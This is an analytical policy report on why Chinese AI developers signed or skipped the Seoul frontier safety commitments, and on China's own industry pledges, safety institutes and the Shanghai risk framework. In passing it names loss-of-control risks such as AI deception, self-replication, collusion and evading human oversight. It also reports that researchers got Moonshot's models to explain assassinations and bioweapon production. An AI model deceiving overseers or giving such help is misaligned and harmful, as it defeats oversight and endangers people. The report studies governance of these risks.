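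Ten of the first sixteen signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added Nvidia, the California start-up Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The twenty signatories then included three Chinese firms, two of them among the eight most important Chinese developers.

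None of the three firms gave an explanation that mentioned the forum. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, made a general statement about the responsibility that comes with powerful AI. MLex asked the British technology ministry about the February 2025 additions and got no reply.

Zhipu's connections may help explain why it signed. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company in 2019, according to CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models. A Tsinghua professor, Ya-Qin Zhang, welcomed the commitments in the British press release. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that in spring 2024, shortly before the summit, Zhang Peng had signed a consensus statement by Chinese and Western scientists on AI risks. He had not previously expressed major concern about such risks. But Li Hang of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed the same statement, and ByteDance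 did not join the Seoul list. An executive's contact with foreign safety researchers may make a company more likely to join, but it does not determine the decision.

Status may also have encouraged some firms to sign. According to Singer, Zhipu ranked third in China's market for language models sold to businesses in 2024. At Seoul it appeared on the same list as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which a young company could reasonably see as a rise in status. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, had less to gain from it. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had been an executive at Google and Microsoft and may have felt comfortable joining them. This is only a plausible reading, and it doesn't explain why other ambitious start-ups, such as Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek, didn't sign.

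Singer thinks the larger firms' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. He makes two points mainly to explain why China later produced its own pledge, but they could also bear on the absence. First, the Seoul text centres on red lines, limits on dangerous capabilities that a developer must not cross without safeguards. These could have looked too restrictive when Beijing was trying to show that it embraced AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Second, he argues that ideas about governance last longer in China when officials can trace them to Chinese roots.

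If red lines were the obstacle, large firms would have refused the same text in Shanghai. If the text's foreign origin was the obstacle, they should have accepted a Chinese version with the same red lines. The Seoul case cannot separate these explanations, because the firms that declined have not said why and the public record doesn't show which of them the organisers asked. One small hint is that representatives of top Chinese companies came to Seoul in person, according to the UK government's closing-day press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Those companies were evidently willing to appear at the forum. They may have objected to the text or lacked approval to sign it, but attending also commits a firm to much less than signing does.

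### The firm signed and the government did not

The Seoul summit produced separate documents for governments, and China endorsed none of them, although Zhipu signed the company commitments. The guest list explains part of this contrast. On 21 May, the day Zhipu's signature became public, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session of leaders, who adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed it, as the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China could therefore hardly have endorsed the leaders' declaration.

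The ministers' meeting on 22 May is better evidence. Chinese officials attended in person, and the British government reported that they took part in the discussion. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union then signed a Ministerial Statement, but China did not. The signatories agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. They identified two severe risks, help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight. These are close to the risks that companies would have to consider in their own frameworks. It is unclear whether the hosts asked China to sign, but they had included it in a discussion of the content.

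China's officials did not commit the state to joint thresholds, while the Chinese company Zhipu promised to set its own. The difference makes sense because a state that agrees to work out shared thresholds with the United States accepts some foreign influence over what counts as dangerous. Zhipu accepted none because of the provisions on home governments. Beijing could also benefit from having a Chinese company on the list without being bound itself, though there is no evidence that it planned this.

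The signature also drew no visible criticism. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported it in one neutral sentence alongside a list of the governments that had adopted the declaration. The newspaper would probably not have mentioned the signature if the authorities had found it embarrassing. Beijing has since tightened its control over AI companies' foreign dealings, so a similar lack of criticism today would be harder to read as consent.

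### The other summits in the series

China's refusal at Seoul looks less like a general policy when it is set beside the other summits.

| Summit | Governments' text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | Seoul Declaration | Did not sign; not invited to the session | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Took part, did not sign | Signed |
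| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Signed | Signed |

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for cooperation and urged developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both China and the United States. According to CSIS, the invitation list was the same as at Seoul, so China was included only among the ministers at Bletchley too, but this limited invitation did not stop it from signing.

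Singer points out that Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, and that it presents the two as complementary. A government that already has its own text can describe a foreign declaration as agreeing with what it already believes. This is an easy way to limit the loss of face, and it worked for Beijing in a forum hosted by Britain.

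The positions reversed at Paris, where China signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States and Britain declined. The host was a Western government and a NATO member, so if the host's alignment decided who signed, the pattern should have been the opposite. The content of the statements looks like the better explanation. The Paris text treated safety as one of several themes, which suited China, whereas the ministers' statement at Seoul called for governments to work on specific thresholds. China and the United States both signed at New Delhi, where the host was allied to neither side, but they had also both signed at Bletchley in Britain, so a neutral host can't have been necessary. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

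These signatures are from governments and are little evidence of what companies have pledged. It is uncertain whether any Chinese developer joined a company pledge at Paris or New Delhi. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives examples of the voluntary outcomes of the first three summits, and the only company text among them is from Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, checks whether they have joined several voluntary schemes, including the Seoul commitments, the reporting scheme for a G7 code and the European Union's code of practice, but no company pledge from Paris or New Delhi. The Seoul commitments are thus still the summit text that outsiders use to judge developers, and the one with well-documented Chinese signatures.

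### What the signatories did afterwards

Signatories were due to publish a framework by the Paris summit, but none of the three Chinese firms did. Zhang and colleagues found that the three still had none at the time of the paper, and that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to keep the promise. The other five were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of the frameworks. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as fully meeting the commitment.

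By December 2025, twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories had published frameworks, but none of the three Chinese ones had. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the twenty companies, the chance that they would include all three Chinese firms is about 5%. That is suggestive, but three firms are too few for strong evidence, and at least two of the twelve had frameworks before the summit. The four companies that joined in February 2025 make a closer comparison because they all signed on the same day, a few days before the deadline. Nvidia and Magic have published frameworks, and MiniMax and 01.AI have not.

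The most recent check, by the Future of Life Institute, used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that Zhipu, listed as Z.ai, still had not published a framework. The institute's index leaves out MiniMax and 01.AI, so the latest finding on them is from Zhang and colleagues. 01.AI's lack of a framework is easier to excuse than the others' because the company has stopped competing to build general-purpose models.

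Signing at Seoul seems to have changed little, since Z.ai, which signed, scores about the same as Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The index gives both a D− overall and for their safety frameworks, with overall scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and the reviewers considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. But it may already have been more open before Seoul, which might also be why it signed.

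Chinese developers may see less point in publishing because they already report to the state. Since 2023, China has required providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessments focus on content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values". A firm that has satisfied its regulator may think that a public document on biological weapons would invite questions without benefiting it. The Future of Life Institute criticises complete deference to official guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of the most severe risks.

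The format's foreign origin is now a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a model framework that other developers could adopt. It has "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards, and "red lines", which can restrict further development or release, and it covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Z.ai therefore had a Chinese template for nearly a year before the index's cut-off date and still published no framework. Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require such frameworks, as California has done since January 2026. The Western record is also partly due to law, since the institute links several recent updates to approaching American and European deadlines.

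Publishing a framework is also a low bar. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published documents against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Companies have since weakened the strictest promise. Anthropic, which had made it most explicitly, dropped its commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate in February 2026, citing problems of collective action. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. A Chinese developer deciding whether to sign now would have good reason to raise its estimate of q, the chance that rivals break the promise.

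Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have shown that Chinese firms will sign commitments in a Western-led forum, even ones that include a demanding promise to halt if a model crosses a threshold. Their record since then makes that promise much less impressive. A company that never publishes a threshold never has to find out whether its model has crossed it, so the promise has constrained the three firms very little. This fits the weak claim about forums, which is that firms will accept undemanding commitments if the setting is tolerable, as the British and Korean one evidently was for these three. Most of the leading Chinese developers did not sign, either because the setting was not enough for them or because nobody asked them. The evidence from Seoul alone is not enough to tell whether any who refused disliked the host or the red lines.

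## The Chinese industry commitments of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Many of the Chinese firms that had not signed the Seoul commitments joined this pledge, whose seventeen signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Comparing it with the Seoul text is the closest available test of the claim about forums, but the two differ in content as well as venue. The Chinese text has no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

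### Who signed, and who gathered them

The signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include most of China's large technology companies. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant Group signed, as did ByteDance through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned, also signed. iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and 360 are older companies, better known for speech recognition, computer vision, business software or cybersecurity than for frontier models. The remaining four signatories were DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The copy in the AGORA database lists DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI as "DeepQuest", "Xiyu" and "Zero One Everything", so English readers can easily miss them.

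Of the eight developers that matter most here, six signed in December 2024, compared with two at Seoul. Moonshot and StepFun signed neither text.

AIIA and CAICT are hard to tell apart in this case. CAICT drafted the commitments and published them through AIIA, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides AIIA. It is unclear how much the companies contributed to the wording.

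The alliance's earlier work gives companies a reason to take its pledges seriously. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020 its working groups, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drafted a joint self-discipline pledge. Chinese regulators later used that work as a basis for their rules governing recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company could therefore have signed in 2024 partly to stay close to the people who might draft the next regulation, and partly out of worry about how the ministry would see a refusal. Both considerations raise the gains from signing in the decision rule, and neither has much to do with face or equal treatment.

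### The six commitments

Commitment 1 is mostly about organisation. Each company appoints someone responsible for safety, sets up a specialised team and manages risk from development through to deployment. Each company also sets "realistic" baselines for risk and takes appropriate safety measures when it releases a model openly. The commitment includes no consequence for a model that falls short of a baseline, though a baseline could in principle work like a Seoul threshold.

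Under Commitment 2, companies red-team their models before each release or update. For large models, they prioritize understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests could show whether a model gives sound medical advice, but probably not whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues quote a stronger version, with continuous testing and "alignment checks" throughout a model's life, but neither phrase is in the AGORA copy.

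Commitments 3 and 4 cover conventional information security. Companies commit to protecting their training data against poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples, and to encrypting business data and limiting access to it. They also commit to monitoring the software and hardware their systems run on, testing it for weaknesses by attacking it themselves, and preparing a response to incidents. Large companies already had commercial reasons to do most of this.

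Under Commitment 5, on transparency, companies agree to disclose their safety measures and explain their models' capabilities, applications and limitations. They can tell the public about possible risks through model documentation or service agreements, so a paragraph in the terms of service might be enough.

Commitment 6 is the only one about frontier risks. In it, companies promise to study dangers in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and to share the findings publicly. They also promise to build AI that helps with pressing social problems.

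Most of the commitments added little to what the companies were already doing or would soon have to consider. Chinese law already required a security assessment before many public releases. Zhang and colleagues describe a recommended national standard from April 2025 that set out criteria for testing models before release across 31 categories of risk, including content, discrimination and reliability. The commitments were probably easy to comply with, and a company probably stood to lose little if a rival broke them, because no clause obliges a company to delay a model while its competitor releases one.

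### How China got an equivalent of a safety institute

The July 2025 version came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Drawing on interviews and Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues trace the association's origins to the decision by Britain and the United States to found AI safety institutes in November 2023. Several Chinese scientists and former officials wanted a counterpart that could join the same discussions. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. The following month, in a decision on economic and social policy, the Communist Party set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it should cover.

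Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, the Beijing researcher who had welcomed the Seoul commitments, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "research network" for AI development and safety. A Tsinghua University institute co-hosted the network's launch in Paris in February 2025.

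CnAISDA's structure avoided a choice between the competitors. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua. CnAISDA uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research centre under the industry ministry with little record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

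CnAISDA can host meetings, represent China abroad and lend its name to documents, but it cannot require a company to submit a model for testing or penalise one that breaks a promise. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published after the Shanghai conference, found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Contact with American organisations is also awkward because in March 2025 the US government put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it.

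In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that the member institutions had set up CnAISDA with government backing. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a review of the conference, no official had confirmed this before. Companies could therefore be reasonably confident that Beijing would not object to their signing a text that carried CnAISDA's name.

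### The July 2025 version

Yu Xiaohui presented the new document at a CnAISDA session of the World AI Conference (WAIC) on 26 July 2025, with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's research centre. It is titled the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework in CAICT's release, which the Chinese security site Secrss republished with the full text in both languages. The document is a longer list of commitments, not a safety framework in the Seoul sense.

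The first five commitments stayed the same apart from small changes to the English, including one to the title. The Chinese title still has the single word *anquan*, while the English now has both "security" and "safety". The preamble was apparently drafted with two audiences in mind. In Chinese, self-discipline is the key to winning the trust of society, and in English it is the basis for the trust of the international community.

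Commitment 6 changed the most. Its heading now includes preventing risks in frontier fields, and companies promise to assess more closely how people might abuse AI systems in these fields and to guard against abuse in high-risk settings. Concordia AI considered this a slight shift towards frontier safety but noted that the text does not define the risks. Yu, who presented the text at the same session, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the text does not list them.

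The revision also dropped the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". The older wording was vague, but it gave companies some reason to study how a system might escape its operators' control. The new wording concerns people who abuse AI. This fits the view Graylin expressed a year later, that work on malicious use would make more progress than work on loss of control.

In the new Commitment 7, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The same clause covers public education, skills training and narrowing the digital divide. A company could satisfy it by speaking at conferences and running training courses, without accepting foreign testing or working towards common standards with foreign developers.

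The website that CAICT and AIIA launched for the commitments listed five more signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. This raised the total from 17 to 22, but none of the five is among the eight main developers, so coverage of frontier AI did not improve. The total was still 22 when CAICT reviewed the scheme in January 2026.

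CAICT had also begun collecting examples of signatories' practices in March 2025. It published 43 from 18 companies, covering the organisation of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods, emergency response and other subjects. Concordia AI found these fairly generic and learned little from them about any individual company. Still, 18 of 22 signatories submitted something within eight months, whereas none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text published the framework they had promised. This is partly because CAICT asked for much less, but it also followed up with its signatories, while the British government mainly kept a list.

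### Whether DeepSeek left the second round

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. The article's writers had researched CnAISDA for a longer paper, which gives the claim some weight, but a reader replied that it was misleading. According to the reply, the so-called second round was AIIA's plan for later work, which no company could yet have signed, and DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original commitments.

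CAICT's January 2026 review counts 22 signatories to the December 2024 commitments. This matches the original 17 plus the five newcomers, which suggests that nobody had left. The review mentions the July 2025 document separately and lists no signatories for it, so the document probably had none. Its opening supports this reading, because it presents the members of CnAISDA, which are research institutes, as launching it. The signatories themselves had launched the December commitments.

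The document is not really a work plan, since it consists of seven first-person commitments and has no schedule of tasks. The confusion is understandable, since Zhang and colleagues write that the five newcomers signed the updated version, and CAICT says in its release that it will work with the "signatory companies" to put the new text into practice.

DeepSeek therefore very probably remained a signatory of the 2024 text, and the public record shows no separate signing round that it could have missed. It is unclear whether DeepSeek contributed to the 43 practices, because four of the 22 signatories did not and the January review does not name them. If DeepSeek was one of the four, AI Frontiers reported a real absence but described it wrongly. The reader counted DeepSeek among the companies that disclosed their practices and linked to CAICT's website, but one comment is weak evidence.

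### Comparing the Chinese and Seoul texts

| Subject | Seoul text, May 2024 | Chinese text, December 2024 | Change in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models at or beyond the current frontier | All AI models, with further tests for large ones | None |
| Risk assessment | Throughout a model's life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Risk management throughout development and deployment | None |
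| Thresholds | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples, and monitoring of how close models come | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | None |
| Safeguards | Measures that keep risk below the thresholds | Measures for finding and reducing risks, with no required level | None |
| If safeguards are not enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent | None |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Safety measures, model limitations and possible risks, with no deadline | None |
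| Internal responsibility | Internal accountability and governance | A designated leader and specialised teams | None |
| Red-teaming | Affirmed as a current practice | Before each release or update | None |
| Data security | Less detailed | Protection against poisoning, encryption and access controls | None |
| System security | Protection of unreleased models, including from insiders | Monitoring, simulated attacks and incident response | None |
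| AI-generated content | Tools for identifying it | No equivalent | None |
| Openly released models | No specific clause | Appropriate safety measures | None |
| Frontier research | Research on the risks of frontier models | Research on bias and uncontrollable behaviour in agents and robots | Misuse in high-risk settings replaces these examples |
| Outside scrutiny | An explanation of how outsiders take part, if at all | General acceptance of oversight by stakeholders | None |
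| International cooperation | Thresholds consistent with agreements that the home government has joined | No equivalent | Take part in global dialogues and share practices |

The Chinese text is more detailed than the Seoul commitments on data and infrastructure. It also covers open release, which matters for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba that publish their models for anyone to download. The two are fairly close on evaluation. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* listed continued investment in safety evaluation among the Seoul commitments, and the Chinese text calls for dedicated experts in simulation and red-teaming.

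The Chinese commitments do not require tools for identifying AI-generated content, but this gap matters less than it appears to because a 2022 regulation already requires companies to label such content conspicuously.

The gap in thresholds is much more serious. Suppose a company's tests show that a new model would give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, and that its safeguards don't work. A Seoul signatory with a sensible threshold would have promised to stop. Under the Chinese text, the company would have to red-team the model and tell the public about possible risks, but could then release it without breaking any of the seven commitments. The UK government highlighted the promise to stop in its Seoul announcement and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had made it.

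The missing framework also matters because, without published thresholds, an outsider cannot tell what result would worry the company. An outsider can check whether a signatory of the Chinese text has a safety team and has described its models, but not whether a release was within the company's own limits.

CAICT is familiar with risk thresholds. Its January 2026 review describes OpenAI's rule that only models of medium risk or lower may be deployed, and recommends that developers set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept. Its Chinese example of red lines, however, is Alibaba's compliance rules on personal data, content, model security and intellectual property. The review's summary of the Seoul commitments mentions testing before release but omits the thresholds and the promise to stop if risks cannot be kept below them. It is unclear whether CAICT considered thresholds too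 strict for its own pledge or expected the companies to refuse them. Singer's suggestion that red lines looked too restrictive for Beijing's economic goals is consistent with either explanation.

The commitments that CnAISDA put its name to five months after its launch in Paris omitted thresholds, which was also at odds with the network's stated aims. According to AI Frontiers, the document it presented at the launch included early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

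### CAICT as a checker

CAICT partly fills the role of checker, which the Seoul text assigns to nobody. In 2025 it tested fifteen models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all signatories. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The tests covered models that write code, and one concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them. In a separate test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and classified this as a new kind of "content security" risk. Both kinds of testing come under *anquan*, though only the first has much to do with the dangers discussed at Seoul.

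In these tests, CAICT evaluated models, not whether companies had kept their commitments. The commitments also don't specify what a company must do after a high-risk rating. In July 2025, CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. In January 2026, it still described testing tied to the commitments as a future step that would help verify companies' disclosures.

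CAICT's independence is also open to question. In its January review, CAICT thanks four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their support. A technical body needs contact with the companies it studies, but ties this close make it less likely to criticize them harshly in public. That may be part of a domestic forum's appeal to companies.

### The Shanghai framework and its missing adopters

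Thresholds reached China separately, through the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework grew out of the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in proportion to capability, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had presented a year earlier.

The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. It divides loss of control into several forms, including AI research without human supervision, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. A developer first uses the known relationship between the scale of training and performance to predict what a planned model will be able to do, then tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. In biology, for example, one red line is a model that lowers the barriers to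 acquiring and spreading harmful agents. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can use existing sets of test questions to judge how close a model is to that line.

This is close in substance to the Seoul model, but it leaves a developer more room than a promise to stop, because crossing a red line does not always lead to restrictions. The laboratory also applied the method to 18 Chinese and foreign models and published the results. It ran some of the tests on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers saw this as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were converging.

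No Chinese company is known to have adopted the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks for five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Another of the institute's indicators, also from November 2025, recorded Z.ai as having published one, but this appears to be a mistake because the institute later found that Z.ai had not. The three companies with failing grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral AI, the last two of which had signed the Seoul text.

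The most recent evidence concerns test results rather than frameworks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests of a frontier text model across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. These figures don't measure compliance with the commitments, because many of the releases came before December 2024 and the text does not require companies to publish results. The report gave no comparable figure for American developers. The findings do suggest that Commitment 5, on transparency, had not made it normal for developers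 to publish safety results.

Companies may be doing more than they publish. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks, how is China* (2026) describes DeepSeek's account of its red-teaming, Alibaba's principles on human oversight and a Tencent safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. These are much closer to the Chinese commitments than to a Seoul framework with thresholds. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot, which had signed neither pledge, had limited the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. Mint had reported in September that Moonshot was reviewing its models after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce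 biological weapons. The researchers' findings seem a likelier reason for the limits than any commitment.

### How much of the higher uptake the forum explains

The Chinese pledge had 17 Chinese signatories when it first came out, compared with one for the Seoul commitments, and the counts later rose to 22 and three. The choice of forum doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Chinese list includes phone makers and mobile operators, while the Seoul text covered only frontier models. A fairer comparison is among the eight main developers, where Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge but not the Seoul commitments, and none did the reverse.

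All four may have signed because the text was easier, or because a body close to their own ministry invited them, which removed any doubt about approval. They may also have preferred a Chinese text for reasons of standing. The four signatures are consistent with each explanation. DeepSeek's case is more complicated because the company was much less prominent in May 2024 than in December, and the Seoul organisers may never have approached it.

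The Seoul list stayed open, and in January 2025 Singer hoped that the Chinese signatories would join it at the Paris summit, since they had already accepted similar language at home. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February. Fourteen other signatories of the Chinese pledge, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, did not. Signing at home may have made the foreign signature easier for MiniMax and 01.AI, much as Beijing released its own governance initiative before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. The other companies may have treated the domestic pledge as a substitute, since they already had a safety commitment to show and had less to gain from a stricter one.

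Moonshot and StepFun did not sign, although the commitments had official backing, and neither company has explained why. Either AIIA did not invite them or they could decline. If they could decline, the other companies' signatures were not simply compulsory.

These facts fit the weak claim, that a congenial forum helps when firms already find the content acceptable. The nearest thing to a test of the strong claim is the Shanghai framework, which had Chinese origins, a Chinese host and thresholds like those of Seoul. More than a year later, it had no known corporate adopters. This is only moderate evidence against the strong claim, because nobody gathered companies to sign the framework and its main author is a laboratory that competes with them. CAICT would be better placed to test the claim. It could add to its own commitments a threshold and a promise to withhold release, then ask the same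 22 companies to sign again.

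## The Shanghai conference, the Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

People who suggest moving safety commitments to Shanghai usually mean the World AI Conference (WAIC), where CAICT presented its revised commitments in July 2025. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the conference a year later, and 29 governments met in the city the day before it opened to found an organisation for AI cooperation. This was an especially good occasion for developers to make commitments under Chinese auspices, but there is no sign that any did.

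### How a trade fair became a diplomatic venue

WAIC has taken place every year since 2018, and the exhibition still attracts most of the visitors. The 2025 exhibition was the largest in its history, with more than 800 companies showing over 3,000 products, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

The conference's political side grew quickly from 2024. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, attended in 2024 and 2025, and nobody of his rank had come before. China also began hosting a ministerial meeting at the conference in 2024. The second, in 2025, brought in more than 30 other countries and international organisations. Judging by the official summary, ministers mostly discussed the gap between countries with and without AI, and the meeting had no immediate result. At the meeting,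 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other governments to help design the cooperation organisation that Li proposed at the same conference.

By 2026 the conference's guests included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 foreign speakers.

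Safety became more prominent at WAIC in 2025, though the number of forums on it grew only slightly. CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutes, ran the first WAIC plenary on safety that year. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance, out of more than 100, up from 15 in 2024.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, writing in DigiChina's collection on the 2026 conference, described leaders and officials speaking in a separate building across the street from the exhibition. They used careful language to signal policy, which companies then interpret and may benefit from following. In the exhibition hall, Moonshot had a plain booth where people who followed it on social media got a chance to win free use of its models. The announcement of its Kimi K3 model during the conference alarmed policymakers in Washington.

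Moonshot got publicity and policy signals at WAIC even though it had signed neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese industry pledge. Most of what a company gains from WAIC comes from attending, so the conference gives it little extra reason to sign anything.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

The conference released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. It has 13 proposals, most of them about innovation, infrastructure and access. The safety provisions, as Concordia AI lists them, include:

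- **Shared testing.** Countries would build common platforms for safety tests and recognise one another's results. This is mutual recognition, where each side accepts tests made under the other's rules as meeting its own. A developer whose model had passed a test in Shanghai would not have to repeat it in Brussels.
- **Threat information.** A global framework would let countries share what they learn about threats, for example when criminals find a way to make a model write malicious software.
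- **Open-source models.** The plan proposes a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for the communities that adapt openly released models. These matter because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.
- **Misuse and research.** Systems for tracing misuse would go along with more spending on safety and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.
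- **The United Nations.** The plan supports an early start for an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and faster work on standards through existing international bodies.

None of these provisions contains a risk threshold or a request that a developer hold back a model. They mostly describe what governments and standards bodies should build, and a company could support all of them without changing its release schedule.

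The plan is not binding and has no signatories. Concordia AI points out that it came out under WAIC's name, not directly from the central government, and that no agency is publicly responsible for carrying it out. A year later, however, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a review from a Fudan University centre, said simply that China had released it. This arrangement suits Beijing, which can claim the plan as a contribution without having to account for its progress.

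The plan's UN provisions have advanced furthest. The General Assembly settled the terms of the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, a month after the plan appeared, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. But governments had agreed to create both in the UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024, so the plan supported a process that was already under way.

Results for the rest of the safety provisions are harder to find. Yao describes global governance as moving from principles to projects since the plan appeared, but the Chinese contributions in the review's summary are open-source models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial applications, not shared testing or threat information. The official statement from the 2026 conference still included a call for governments to "facilitate mutual recognition of standards", which suggests little had come of the idea in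 a year. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's collection that China's economic planning agency issued a new action plan on AI development cooperation around the same time, promising public scientific goods for the Global South.

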